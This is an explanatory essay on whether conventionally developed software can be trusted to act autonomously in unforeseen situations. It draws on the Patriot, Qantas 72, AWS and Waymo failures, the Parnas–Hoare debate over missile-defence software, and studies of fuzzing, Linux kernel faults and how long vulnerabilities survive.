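# Can conventionally developed software be made reliable enough for autonomy in unanticipated situations?

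## What conventional software development is and what autonomy demands of it

In conventional software development, programmers write code, test it on a sample of the inputs it may receive, release it, and fix the faults that turn up in use. Most software is made this way, and most of it works well enough. An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi, is a machine or program that decides and acts with little or no human help. Some computer scientists, beginning with David Parnas in his 1985 essays on missile defence, have argued that conventional development cannot make software trustworthy enough to act alone in situations its developers did not foresee. The argument has several steps, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

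### One fault from mistake to repair

Engineers divide what most people call a bug into three things: failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines them in terms that grew out of committee work begun in 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, often a defect in a program or design. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. A fault may also exist for years without causing an error, and during that time it is called latent.

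The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, had a fault whose full history is documented. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced it to the system's clock. The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a target would appear next, it had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part. Its registers held only 24 bits, so each conversion lost a little precision, and the programmers did not correct for this. After the system had run for one hour, the computed time was off by 0.0034 seconds, which shifted the area of sky the radar searched by about 7 metres. This hardly mattered for the use the Army had planned. The system was to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, and would run for only a few hours at each site.

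In the Gulf War of 1991 the Army used Patriots in fixed positions against Scud missiles flying at about Mach 5, and some crews left them running for days. The inaccuracy grew with the running time and with the speed of the target. On 11 February the project office received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate the system would lose a Scud after about 20 hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. On 25 February, the day before the corrected software arrived, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours and its search area was off by about 687 metres. It did not track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

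The imprecise conversion was the fault, the drifting time was the error, and the missed Scud was the failure. The trigger was an outlier condition, the engineering term for a rare input, load, timing or hardware state at or beyond the edge of what the developers tested. Operators can prevent such a failure only if they have the information they need to act. The crew at Dhahran could have prevented this one by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but nobody had told them they needed to.

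On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send bursts of false readings. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report of Australia's transport accident investigators, explains that if one unit's figure for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air differed from the other two, the flight control computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method failed when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers pitched the nose down. The peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations carried out when Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992 had not revealed the flaw.

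The pilots had received no message that the unit's air data were bad. According to the ATSB, the captain saw that the speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he stopped relying on his own. When the nose dropped, he pulled back on the sidestick, and the aircraft responded after about two seconds. He later flew by hand to the nearest suitable airport. The first plunge injured most of the 119 or more people hurt, so he did not prevent the harm, but he doubted a source that the computers still accepted and decided to abandon the planned flight.

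Automation can sometimes catch a failure. When a JetBlue A320 pitched down near Tampa on 30 October 2025, the autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, according to the preliminary notice in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. Ten people were still hurt. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, Airbus found that one software version left a flight control computer vulnerable to solar flares and had airlines replace that version. But no solar particle storm was under way at the time, and SIDC, the Belgian solar data centre, reported that most specialists suspected a cosmic ray had flipped bits in memory.

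In the same month, Amazon's cloud business had a failure that its automation could not undo. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several copies of a program that kept the network addresses of a large database service up to date. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but it ran unusually slowly, and by the time it wrote its list it was overwriting a newer one. A second copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, which removed every address. The deletion also blocked all later updates, so engineers had to restore the records by hand. When a connected system jammed soon afterwards, the engineers had no established procedure for it. They worked out that they could slow the incoming work and restart selected machines, and this kind of improvisation is hard to program in advance.

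### Reliability, robustness and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Krishnan, 2003) defines it as the probability that the system survives throughout the interval from 0 to t. If failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour, this probability is R(t) = e^(−λt), and when λt is small, the chance of a failure is approximately λt. Ultra-reliability means a failure rate below one in ten million per hour. At exactly that rate, a ten-hour run has about one chance in a million of failing. But a thousand vehicles running day and night would accumulate about 8.8 million hours in a year, with about one failure expected among them.

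Robustness is the ability to behave acceptably under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A ticket machine that always sells the right ticket but freezes when someone presses two buttons at once is reliable under its stated conditions but not robust. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A train that brakes to a halt at any sign of a problem may be safe but unreliable.

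All of this depends on a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. A system can meet its specification and still do harm. The air data units on the Qantas aircraft had sent such spikes only three known times in 128 million hours of operation, and they met the manufacturer's reliability requirement. The flaw in the flight control computers had caused one known pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours, which the certification rules allowed for an effect of that severity. This rate is lower than ultra-reliability requires, although one event gives only a rough estimate. It is also evidence in favour of ordinary development when combined with heavy review and pilots on board.

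Avižienis and colleagues call it a specification fault when a service complies with its specification but is still unacceptable, and they add that people may recognise the fault only from its consequences. A figure for reliability "under stated conditions" therefore covers only the conditions someone stated. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses "reliable" more broadly, to describe a system that makes good decisions in all situations. That is closer to what the public wants from a driverless car, but it is much harder to measure.

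### What makes a system autonomous

Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. They grade autonomy largely by what the human must still do. Partial autonomy requires the operator to watch throughout and be ready to step in at once. Conditional autonomy allows the operator to look away, but they must respond to a request. High autonomy allows the operator to leave the system alone in certain circumstances, such as within a certain area, and full autonomy never requires human intervention. A system's operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to operate. Designers can often achieve a higher level of autonomy by narrowing what the system does. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner needs no supervision because it only crosses floors and avoids furniture.

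*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) defines autonomous behaviour in more detail, by five functions that a system carries out with little or no intervention from people or other systems. Its introduction illustrates the difficulty with a robot that parks customers' cars. Perception takes in signals from cameras and other sensors and extracts what is relevant, such as the outline of a car and the people near it. Reflection uses this to build and update a model of the surroundings, so that a person who walks behind a pillar stays in the model. Goal management chooses the current goals, perhaps putting a bystander's safety above the next customer's wait. Planning computes the actions to reach those goals. Self-adaptation adjusts the goals, and the ways of choosing and planning, as the system learns.

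By this definition, Amazon's address-keeping programs were automatic but hardly autonomous, since they applied one fixed procedure to one task. The Patriot's computer also worked within a narrow routine that other people had set up. With each additional function, the software takes over a judgement that an operator used to make, and the operator loses a chance to notice something odd.

### Three kinds of surprise

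People say that a system met something "unexpected" in at least three different circumstances, and the remedies differ.

The mildest case is one that the specification covers but nobody tested. Suppose the parking robot's specification requires it to check the cabin for passengers, and its developers tested this only with child-sized dummies in child seats. The specification still requires the robot to find a child asleep on the floor under a coat, which the developers never tested. The Qantas spikes are another example, because the flight control system had three data units so that it could tolerate a bad one. More testing or a proof might find such a case.

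A specification can also omit a foreseeable case. If it requires only that the robot put each car in a free bay without hitting anything, the robot can meet it while locking a child in a hot car. Harel and colleagues ask whether the robot will discover a forgotten child or a pet asleep under the car, and what it will do if someone runs after it shouting. Anyone might think of these questions, but a team can still leave them out, and testing against the incomplete specification won't reveal the omission. Adding the case to the specification may not be enough, because the developers must still decide whether the robot should wait, sound an alarm or call the owner.

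A case close to the pet-under-the-car example happened in San Francisco on 27 October 2025. A driverless Waymo taxi was waiting for passengers when Kit Kat, a well-known shop cat, went underneath. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes how a bystander crouched by the car to lure him out, and how the taxi pulled away and killed him once she had moved clear of its path. Waymo first said that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", but Mission Local (2025) reported that footage showed him there for about 25 seconds. The company confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath and pointed out that human drivers cannot see under their cars either. That reply is fair about the cat but weaker about the bystander, because a driver might well have wondered why a woman was peering under the car, and she could have spoken to a driver. People outside a Waymo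 had only a code to scan, which led to a web page with contact details.

Experts explained the failure differently. The roboticist Missy Cummings told Mission Local that such vehicles forget whatever passes out of view, which would be a failure of reflection. The law professor Matthew Wansley told The New York Times that the car probably could not recognize that her crouching might signal a problem, which is closer to a failure of perception. The onboard video might have shown which explanation was right, but Waymo did not respond to a request for it. In either case, the general situation had been described in print six years earlier, so it was foreseeable. None of this makes the taxis worse than human drivers overall. Human drivers kill hundreds of animals and dozens of people a year in the city, and Waymo's own peer-reviewed research found that its cars had far fewer crashes.

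The hardest situations to handle are those nobody could have described beforehand. They can only be illustrated approximately, because any example an author can describe is foreseeable. For instance, ten years after release, the parking robot might face a kind of vehicle or a customer habit that did not exist when its developers wrote the specification. Harel and colleagues say such situations arise because new objects, properties and events appear in the world, and because the number of combinations of known conditions grows exponentially. Just 40 conditions that may each be present or absent give about a trillion combinations. They add that existing specification languages cannot express some conditions that people can imagine, which is one reason they call for a new engineering foundation, which they name autonomics.

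An unanticipated situation, strictly speaking, is one that the developers did not list and gave no instructions for, whether because they overlooked it or because they could not describe it. A situation that they wrote instructions for but never tested does not qualify, although it may look the same to someone watching the robot.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case against conventional development for autonomous systems runs as follows.

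1. Faults remain. A large program developed in the conventional way goes into use with latent faults in it.
2. Rare conditions trigger them. Over a long period of use, outlier conditions occur and turn some latent faults into failures.
3. Testing and backups cannot show that this is rare enough. Where failure can kill, the target may be ultra-reliability. Tests cover too few hours to demonstrate it, and backup versions may suffer a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for the same reason.
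4. Some situations lie outside every specification, so that even a program without faults, in the sense of meeting its specification perfectly, has no right answer prepared for them.
5. Repair after the event comes too late. An autonomous system acts before anyone can step in, and some of the harm is permanent.

The conclusion is that nobody should trust software of this kind to act without human help in situations its developers did not anticipate.

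The first three premises concern behaviour inside the specification. The third is about evidence, since a program might be reliable enough without anyone being able to show it. That premise will worry a regulator, who must decide before the first journey, more than someone who judges systems by their record in use. The fourth would hold even if every program were perfect. But human drivers have no complete specification either, so it counts against software only if people handle unlisted cases better. How much the fifth matters depends on the task. Amazon's engineers restored the missing addresses in under three hours. The wider disruption lasted most of a day, but customers could resume work afterwards, whereas at Dhahran the repair came a day too late.

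Proposed remedies also address different premises. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification, is relevant to the first three but does not affect the fourth. Memory safety, a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory outside what it was given, rules out one class of faults. A runtime monitor, a small component that checks a running system and switches it to a safe action when it reaches a limit, addresses the fifth if a safe action exists and someone chose the right limit.

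## Parnas's case against conventional development and Hoare's case that it works

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight using sensors and weapons in space and on the ground, with computers directing the battle. In 1985 the Pentagon office in charge asked nine scientists to advise it on the computing. One was David Parnas, who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had not previously objected to defence research. He resigned on 28 June. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that Parnas reached his conclusions after attending the panel's first meeting.

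Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) collects the eight short essays he sent with his letter. The last is about how the Pentagon funds research. The other seven explain why he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for this system, and much of his reasoning applies to other software too.

### Why engineers cannot interpolate between software tests

If a beam bends two millimetres under one tonne and four under two tonnes, an engineer can expect it to bend about three millimetres under a tonne and a half without testing that load. Continuous functions describe the beam's behaviour, so a small change in the load changes the bend only slightly. Parnas explains that mathematics and a limited number of tests will rule out surprises as long as the engineer keeps every component within its normal operating range.

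Programs give no such assurance. A program that tracks 1,000 targets correctly may crash at 1,001 if a programmer set aside room for only 1,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* (2014), an essay on missile defence, describes six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first flight from Hawaii to Japan. The pilots lost navigation, fuel information and much of their communications. They followed their refuelling tankers back in clear weather, and programmers fixed the fault within 48 hours.

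Digital systems built before computers had so few states that engineers could test them all. A computer chip has far too many states for that, but its designers build it largely from copies of small circuits, which they can test exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of states and very little repetition. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

Parnas saw two ways to reduce the difficulty. Programmers can divide a program into small modules and analyse each one completely, and they can use mathematical logic, which can handle discontinuous functions, where other engineers use calculus. In 1985 neither was sufficient, because people could not keep track of all the ways in which many modules might interact, and the logical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program itself.

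### "Think like a computer"

A teacher once told Parnas that he taught programming by telling students to "think like a computer." The students wrote down what the computer had to do first, then next, and so on to the end. Parnas had learned the same way and thought the method worked well on problems too small to be important.

Programming becomes difficult when an action depends on information that isn't available until the program runs. The program then has to branch, and the programmer must remember how it could have reached each point. Loops add more routes to the same points. Variables record earlier events, and the programmer must remember what each one means and when its value is valid. Eventually the programmer forgets something. If the mistake rarely matters, it may stay hidden until the program is in use. Whoever repairs it has to remember all the same things and may introduce a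 new fault.

The number of routes grows again when events arrive from several sources in an unpredictable order. When several computers run at once, there is no single sequence to think through. Parnas gives the example of a space shuttle that, despite extensive testing, could not start its flight because the wrong combination of sequences occurred. He adds that professionals, like students, wrote programs by thinking through the expected order of execution, and that he had yet to find a substantial program in practical use that was not structured that way.

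Parnas also explains why so much software is nevertheless good enough to use. He calls programming "a trial and error craft". People write programs without expecting them to be right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting them as writing them. A company releases a program when the rate at which testers find new errors has slowed to a level that managers accept. Users then learn to avoid the remaining errors until an improved version arrives. Parnas accepts that conventional development produces useful software, but argues that because it depends on trials, it is inadequate for large real-time systems that must be reliable when first used.

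### Six properties of the missile-defence software

Parnas listed six characteristics of the proposed system and drew a consequence from each.

1. Nobody would know exactly how the enemy's missiles and decoys behaved until the battle. Programmers have to make assumptions about targets in order to write the code that recognises and tracks them, and the enemy could change the targets on the day.
2. Nobody could predict which computers, weapons and communication channels would still be working, because the attacker would try to disable them.
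3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it. Even small changes to the software of military aircraft required ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still appeared in battle.
4. The battle would be too short for people to intervene or repair the program. In earlier wars they could: programmers had travelled by helicopter to Navy ships, and the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam still carried debugging notes.
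5. The computers would have to meet absolute deadlines, but the amount of work would depend on the attack, so programmers could not plan for a worst case.
6. The system would join many kinds of sensor and weapon, most with large programs of their own that different teams would keep changing. The combined software would be much larger than anything yet attempted.

Engineers usually handle the loss of equipment with "fail-soft" software, which keeps working at a reduced level when parts of a system break. Parnas had seen it succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, component failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. A telephone exchange comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions. Missile defence met none of them, since an attacker would destroy many components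 at once, by methods chosen to be unfamiliar.

### Why he expected no rescue from research

Parnas had spent years trying to improve programming methods. In 1977 two US Navy laboratories asked him to show what academic ideas could do by building a second version of one of the Navy's real-time programs. The project was planned to take two to four years but was still going in 1985. By then it had shown that a team could write complete requirements and precise module specifications for military software, but not yet that the result was reliable code that ran fast enough in the memory available. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them. They worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built a missile-defence battle system. Parnas wrote that he could not build one even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to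 change that.

Parnas divided artificial intelligence into two kinds of work. The first used computers to solve problems that had previously needed human intelligence. He admired some of this work, but its solutions were specific to each problem and offered no general technique to borrow. The second encoded the rules of thumb that human experts said they used. Those rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and developers added a new one whenever they met a case that the old ones did not cover. This was trial and error again, and Parnas trusted such programs less than ordinary ones because "one never knows when the program will fail". There were also no experts who could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so a program would have had no expert rules to copy.

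"Automatic programming" meant that a person would write a specification and a computer would produce the program. Parnas found the phrase in a paper from the 1940s, where it referred to a program that punched the right holes in paper tape. He concluded that it had always been a flattering name for programming in a more convenient language than programmers already had. People make mistakes in specifications as they do in programs, and for missile defence nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification.

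Parnas raised the same objection to mathematical proof. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that carried out neatly defined mathematical tasks. Even if size were no obstacle, a proof would be only as good as its specification. He also knew of no technique for proving that a program would work correctly despite unknown hardware failures and errors in its input data.

### The replies of 1985

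Commander James Offutt, the Pentagon official who received the letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current techniques would not produce reliable programs. He said that the purpose of the research was to find better techniques, and that simulation would allow realistic testing.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the group conceded that the software would contain errors because of its size, that nobody could test the full system short of a war, and that no single technology, including proof and artificial intelligence, would be sufficient. But the group still thought the software feasible. It criticised the military's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an addition worth less than five percent of the cost, and it wanted to redesign the system to make the software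 easier to write.

In a tightly coordinated defence, the computers share a record of every object in the sky and give each weapon its best target. The group proposed a looser hierarchy, similar to a military chain of command. Small clusters of satellites would choose targets using their own sensors and send only summaries upwards, so some weapons would fire at the same missile. The group's preliminary analysis and simulations suggested that destroying the same number of targets while the missiles' engines were still burning would take only about 20 percent more shots. In return, the programs would be simpler, and an error in one cluster would do only local damage.

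Engineers could also test one group and infer how the whole would perform. The military already reasoned this way about its own nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 missiles reached their targets in tests, planners assumed that a similar proportion would do so in war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

This answers the objections about size and coordination well, and partly answers the one about testing. It is a weaker answer to the problem of an inventive enemy. If every group of satellites runs the same program and meets the same unfamiliar decoy, all of them may make the same mistake (a common-cause failure). Partly for this reason, the Eastport Study Group wanted different companies to build different parts. It also admitted that the coordination needed while the warheads coasted through space would be hard to test directly. The builders would therefore have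 to rely on simulations, which can include only the attacks that their designers think of.

The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas took the president's goal literally. The group expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and a system with faults might achieve that. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 master's thesis by Adams, reports that Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, asked how good would be good enough. Brooks saw no reason why existing technology could not produce the software. Parnas replied that a defence is good enough only if its owners know, with high confidence, that it will not fail catastrophically.

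Both sides appealed to the telephone network. According to Adams, Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T Bell Laboratories said that the network already demonstrated most of the essential features of a battle-management system. Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that people could build reliable software where they knew the requirements and could predict and control its behaviour, as they could for telephones. Designers and maintainers at Bell Laboratories wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when first added to the network, even after rigorous tests.

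The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, systematically compared the telephone system with missile defence. As Adams summarises it, the telephone system had had extensive use and abuse, a predictable environment, failures with minor consequences, stable requirements and a well-understood predecessor, all of which missile defence lacked. The study found no way to ensure that missile defence software would not fail catastrophically on first use.

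Herbert Lin, a researcher at MIT, had taken up the problem before Parnas resigned. An early draft of his *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985), dated February of that year, was already circulating widely, and in its title Lin asked whether the problem was insoluble. According to the summary printed above his Scientific American article that December, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible". Parnas argued mainly from the nature of programs and of the task, whereas Lin relied more on the record of other large systems. He told Mohr that the basic lesson of that record was that "no program works the first time". In another article, which Adams quotes, he concluded that the public should have very little confidence in a system that no one person could understand, nobody could certify as free of errors,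 and nobody could test in operation.

Adams gives an example that supports this view. A worldwide military communication network sent messages satisfactorily in routine operation, but its performance fell sharply during an exercise that connected additional regional centres. He also cites an estimate that programmers have a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new error when they remove one.

### Hoare's question

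Parnas's argument rests on software's record, so it can weaken as that record changes. Tony Hoare, an Oxford computer scientist who worked on proving programs correct, re-examined the record eleven years after Parnas in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996). He estimated that professionally written programs reach customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors. Yet telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year, and aircraft were flying with millions.

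Hoare also cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, which traced only about ten to software errors. That figure cannot include the 28 soldiers killed when the Patriot failed at Dhahran, but even with them, the total was far below what the warnings had led people to expect.

Hoare gave several explanations for why conventional development works, beginning with management. The best organisations studied the customer's needs before anyone wrote code, and their most experienced designers reviewed each specification. At every later stage a programmer had to persuade a group of colleagues that the work was correct. If they were not satisfied, the programmer redid it, and managers knew immediately that delivery would be late.

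Testing was harder to explain, because tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. Hoare drew a comparison with manufacturing, where good managers who find a faulty product look for the cause on the production line instead of just mending the product. In the same way, a severe test is mainly useful as a check on the programmers' methods and skill. If they design the tests before writing the code, and the code passes first time, there is probably little wrong with how they work.

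Most programmers simply fixed each error and carried on. Hoare likened this to swatting the mosquitoes that bite instead of draining the swamp. Swatting works, though it ought to be futile, if some mosquitoes bite at once and the rest, which are more numerous, hardly ever bite. Customers use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so they soon run into the errors on the paths they use. Once programmers have corrected those, the rate of new error reports falls to a low and almost constant level.

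Hoare then estimated how many errors remain. Analysis of a typical late error often suggests that the same circumstances will not arise again for 5,000 years. If customers report a hundred different such errors every year, the program must contain about half a million (100 × 5,000). Removing a fifth of them at a hundred a year would take a thousand years, even if no correction introduced a new error. Hoare thought it was better for everyone to leave such errors alone at that stage.

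Hoare's remaining explanation was over-engineering. As memory and computing power became cheaper, programmers could avoid clever but risky techniques and check again for problems that other code should already have prevented. In some systems, checking programs search the main tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values. He says such checks have lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. He adds that occasional loss of data goes unnoticed in a telephone exchange but would be unacceptable in air traffic control. The added code may also introduce errors.

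Despite his title, Hoare thought theory had mattered. Research on proof had helped to develop or justify practices that programmers had adopted, including clearer program structures, automatic checks on data types, and ways of hiding one module's details from the rest. He still recommended proof for the parts of a system that coordinate simultaneous activities or recover from breakdowns, where an error that depends on timing can escape every test for years and then cost millions.

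### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because Parnas is concerned with a program on its first day of real use, and Hoare mainly with one that customers have used for years. Hoare says that the error rate often rises sharply again when a supplier delivers a new version. In a letter that Adams quotes, Parnas wrote that error counts "make excellent diversions", but that what matters is whether the software works acceptably when customers first use it.

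By Hoare's numbers, if new errors turn up evenly at a hundred a year, a half-hour period has only about one chance in 175 of containing one. That low rate can't be assumed for missile defence, because it applies to paths that users have already explored, and a first nuclear battle would send the program down thousands of paths that nobody had used. The enemy would also be looking for the rare errors that ordinary customers never meet. In a 2012 reassessment of Hoare's paper, the computer scientist John Regehr found that computers still mostly worked after another 16 years of growth, but that security had become their great weakness, because an intruder can deliberately trigger an error that would otherwise stay hidden for 5,000 years.

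The Patriot's later history offers some evidence for both men. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the system had intercepted six targets on a test range before the Gulf War. In the war it missed at least 28 of 29, by the estimate the essay accepts, largely because the Scuds broke up on re-entry and flew in corkscrews. This is close to what Parnas had warned about, since the designers' assumptions about targets turned out to be wrong.

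By the Iraq war of 2003 the Army had a more advanced version of the Patriot and reported nine successes against nine missiles. That fits Hoare's account of improvement through use, although the new version was more than the old one with its faults repaired. In the same war Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The essay notes that friendly aircraft are often present in combat but absent from test ranges.

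Some of Hoare's mechanisms, including reviews, careful specifications and severe tests, are applied before release and so do not depend on earlier use. There is evidence that they can make software work the first time. The Eastport Study Group noted in 1985 that errors in the space shuttle's software had delayed launches, but none had appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. This counts against any claim that conventional development can never produce software that is reliable on first use. However, the shuttle's engineers knew the physics of the flight in advance, could rehearse it on the ground, and faced no enemy trying to surprise them.

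### Which premises have aged

Parnas's 1985 objection about size is now mostly out of date. According to Adams, estimates for the missile-defence software ranged from 10 million to more than 40 million lines. In 1996 Hoare reported that programs of tens of millions of lines were in daily use, although they had grown to that size gradually while in service. The 500-line limit on proofs is also out of date, because researchers have since verified much larger programs. Parnas's criticism of artificial intelligence was aimed at hand-written rules, whereas present-day systems mostly learn from data. But his complaint that nobody knows when such a program will fail applies to both.

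Some of the six properties are particular to war, since few other systems face an opponent who both prepares new inputs in secret and tries to destroy the computers. The rest applies to software in general. Programs lack continuity, so success at two tested points does not guarantee success between them. Neither proof nor automatic programming can correct a specification that leaves out something important. Improving a program through use requires somebody to use it, and to survive its failures, before it becomes reliable.

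A driverless taxi is in a much better position than missile defence was, because its makers can test it on the streets where it will work, and a fleet repeats similar journeys thousands of times while programmers correct what goes wrong. Hoare's explanation of reliability should apply to situations that recur. But when a taxi meets a situation that no car in the fleet has met before, it is in effect being used for the first time, and it may have only seconds to act.

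## Whether software has become more reliable

Hoare's explanation of why software works without proof depends on how software has performed in use, so it matters whether that performance is improving. People who argue about this often have different quantities in mind. Faults per line reflects how carefully programmers write, while total faults is the number left in the whole program. Users notice failures per hour of use. Harm per failure depends mainly on what the software controls and how many people rely on it at once.

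These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose the first version of a billing program has ten faults that each cause a failure about once every 1,000 hours, and many others that hardly ever do. For the second version, the programmers correct those ten and write more carefully, but they also triple the program's size. Each remaining fault now causes a failure only once in 100 million hours. Meanwhile, the company has moved all its customers onto one shared system.

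| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1 million | 3 million |
| Faults per thousand lines | 2 | 1 |
| Total faults | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Failures | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 33,000 hours |
| Harm per failure | 1 user loses a minute | 10,000 users lose an hour |

Faults per line have halved, total faults have risen by half, and failures are over 300 times rarer. Yet the time that users lose has risen from about 0.01 to 18 minutes per hour of operation. Someone who looked at only one of these measures could conclude that the program had become much better or much worse.

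### Thirty years of random input

The longest series of studies comes from Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin. In 1988 the group began feeding random characters to the small programs that come with the Unix operating system, such as text formatters and file-transfer tools. In this method, called fuzz testing, a program fails if it crashes or hangs. According to *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter on the series, the original study covered 88 programs on six versions of Unix and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of the programs on each system.

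Five years after publishing those results, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found that every system they could compare had improved noticeably. The failure rate on Linux, then a new, free version of Unix, was 9 percent. They also simulated an outlier condition, a computer that had run out of memory, and almost half the programs they tried crashed. In 2006 the group tested Apple's macOS, and 7 percent of the utilities failed.

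After that the improvement stopped. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, reported failures in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux (12 percent), 12 of 76 on macOS (16 percent) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, another free version of Unix (19 percent). Part of the rise comes from larger test inputs, which went up to about 100 megabytes, compared with 100 kilobytes in the earlier studies. Three of the Linux programs failed only on inputs above the old limit. Without those failures the Linux rate is 8 percent, about the same as in 1995. Leaving out such failures on macOS lowers its rate to 11 or 12 percent, which is still above the 2006 figure.

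Some of the failures had very simple triggers. Bison, a tool that programmers use to build other tools, hung when its entire input was a single carriage return. Miller and colleagues traced each failure to its cause and often found when the fault was introduced. Faults in five of the programs dated from 1994, and a fault in another dated from 2019. The group had made its tools public from the start, so any developer could have run the same tests with little effort. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), in which the security company's engineers reran the old tests on Linux, was somewhat more positive. The engineers still found bugs but saw progress since 1995.

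The series measures robustness more than reliability, since people rarely give a debugging tool ten megabytes of random characters. It also gives an obscure utility the same weight as one that millions use. A flat failure rate over 25 years is therefore compatible with Hoare's account, in which programmers correct the faults that customers run into and leave the rest. The flat rate is still a concern for systems that must handle inputs nobody expected.

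### Counting faults in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program. In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) searched every major version of the Linux kernel released between December 2003 and July 2011. Their software looked for about a dozen known kinds of mistake, such as using memory after releasing it, or locking shared data and never unlocking it. It produced 51,449 reports. They merged reports of the same code in successive versions, which left 5,169, then checked these by hand and judged 3,146 to be real faults.

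Over those years the kernel grew by 160 percent and the number of faults present rose by 12.5 percent, so faults per line fell by 57 percent (1.125 divided by 2.6 is 0.43). As in the invented billing program, total faults rose while faults per line fell, though the kernel's total rose much less. Programmers were introducing these faults at a growing rate, but in many versions they removed even more than they added. The trend had been much worse earlier. Between version 1.0 in 1994 and early 2001, the code grew 17-fold and the faults in a similar count grew 33-fold.

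This is good evidence that conventional development can improve, but it covers only mistakes that a program can detect from the source code. The count would not include a wrong formula or a missing requirement. The study also does not measure failures per hour, although its data on how long faults survived offer a hint. The average fault survived for two and a half to three years but, as Hoare's explanation predicts, the kinds most likely to cause a visible crash or hang survived for as little as one year.

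### How old vulnerabilities are when someone finds them

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. For *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 free software projects, including Linux, the Firefox browser and PHP, a language for building websites. For 1,171 of them, records showed which code change had introduced the fault. For the rest, they estimated when the fault was introduced from the history of the lines that programmers later corrected. In tests on the known cases, this method worked well for averages but not for individual vulnerabilities.

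The average age at repair was 1,501 days, or about four years. It ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to nearly nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. A second study, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, 2023), found that half of the vulnerabilities examined had remained unfixed for more than a year.

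The ages closely followed an exponential distribution, the pattern of radioactive decay. If the average life is τ years, the share of vulnerabilities still present after t years is e^(−t/τ). A vulnerability that has survived for ten years is therefore as likely to be removed in the next month as one introduced yesterday. With an average life of 1,501 days, half are gone after about 1,040 days. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, and nobody knows how many others there are.

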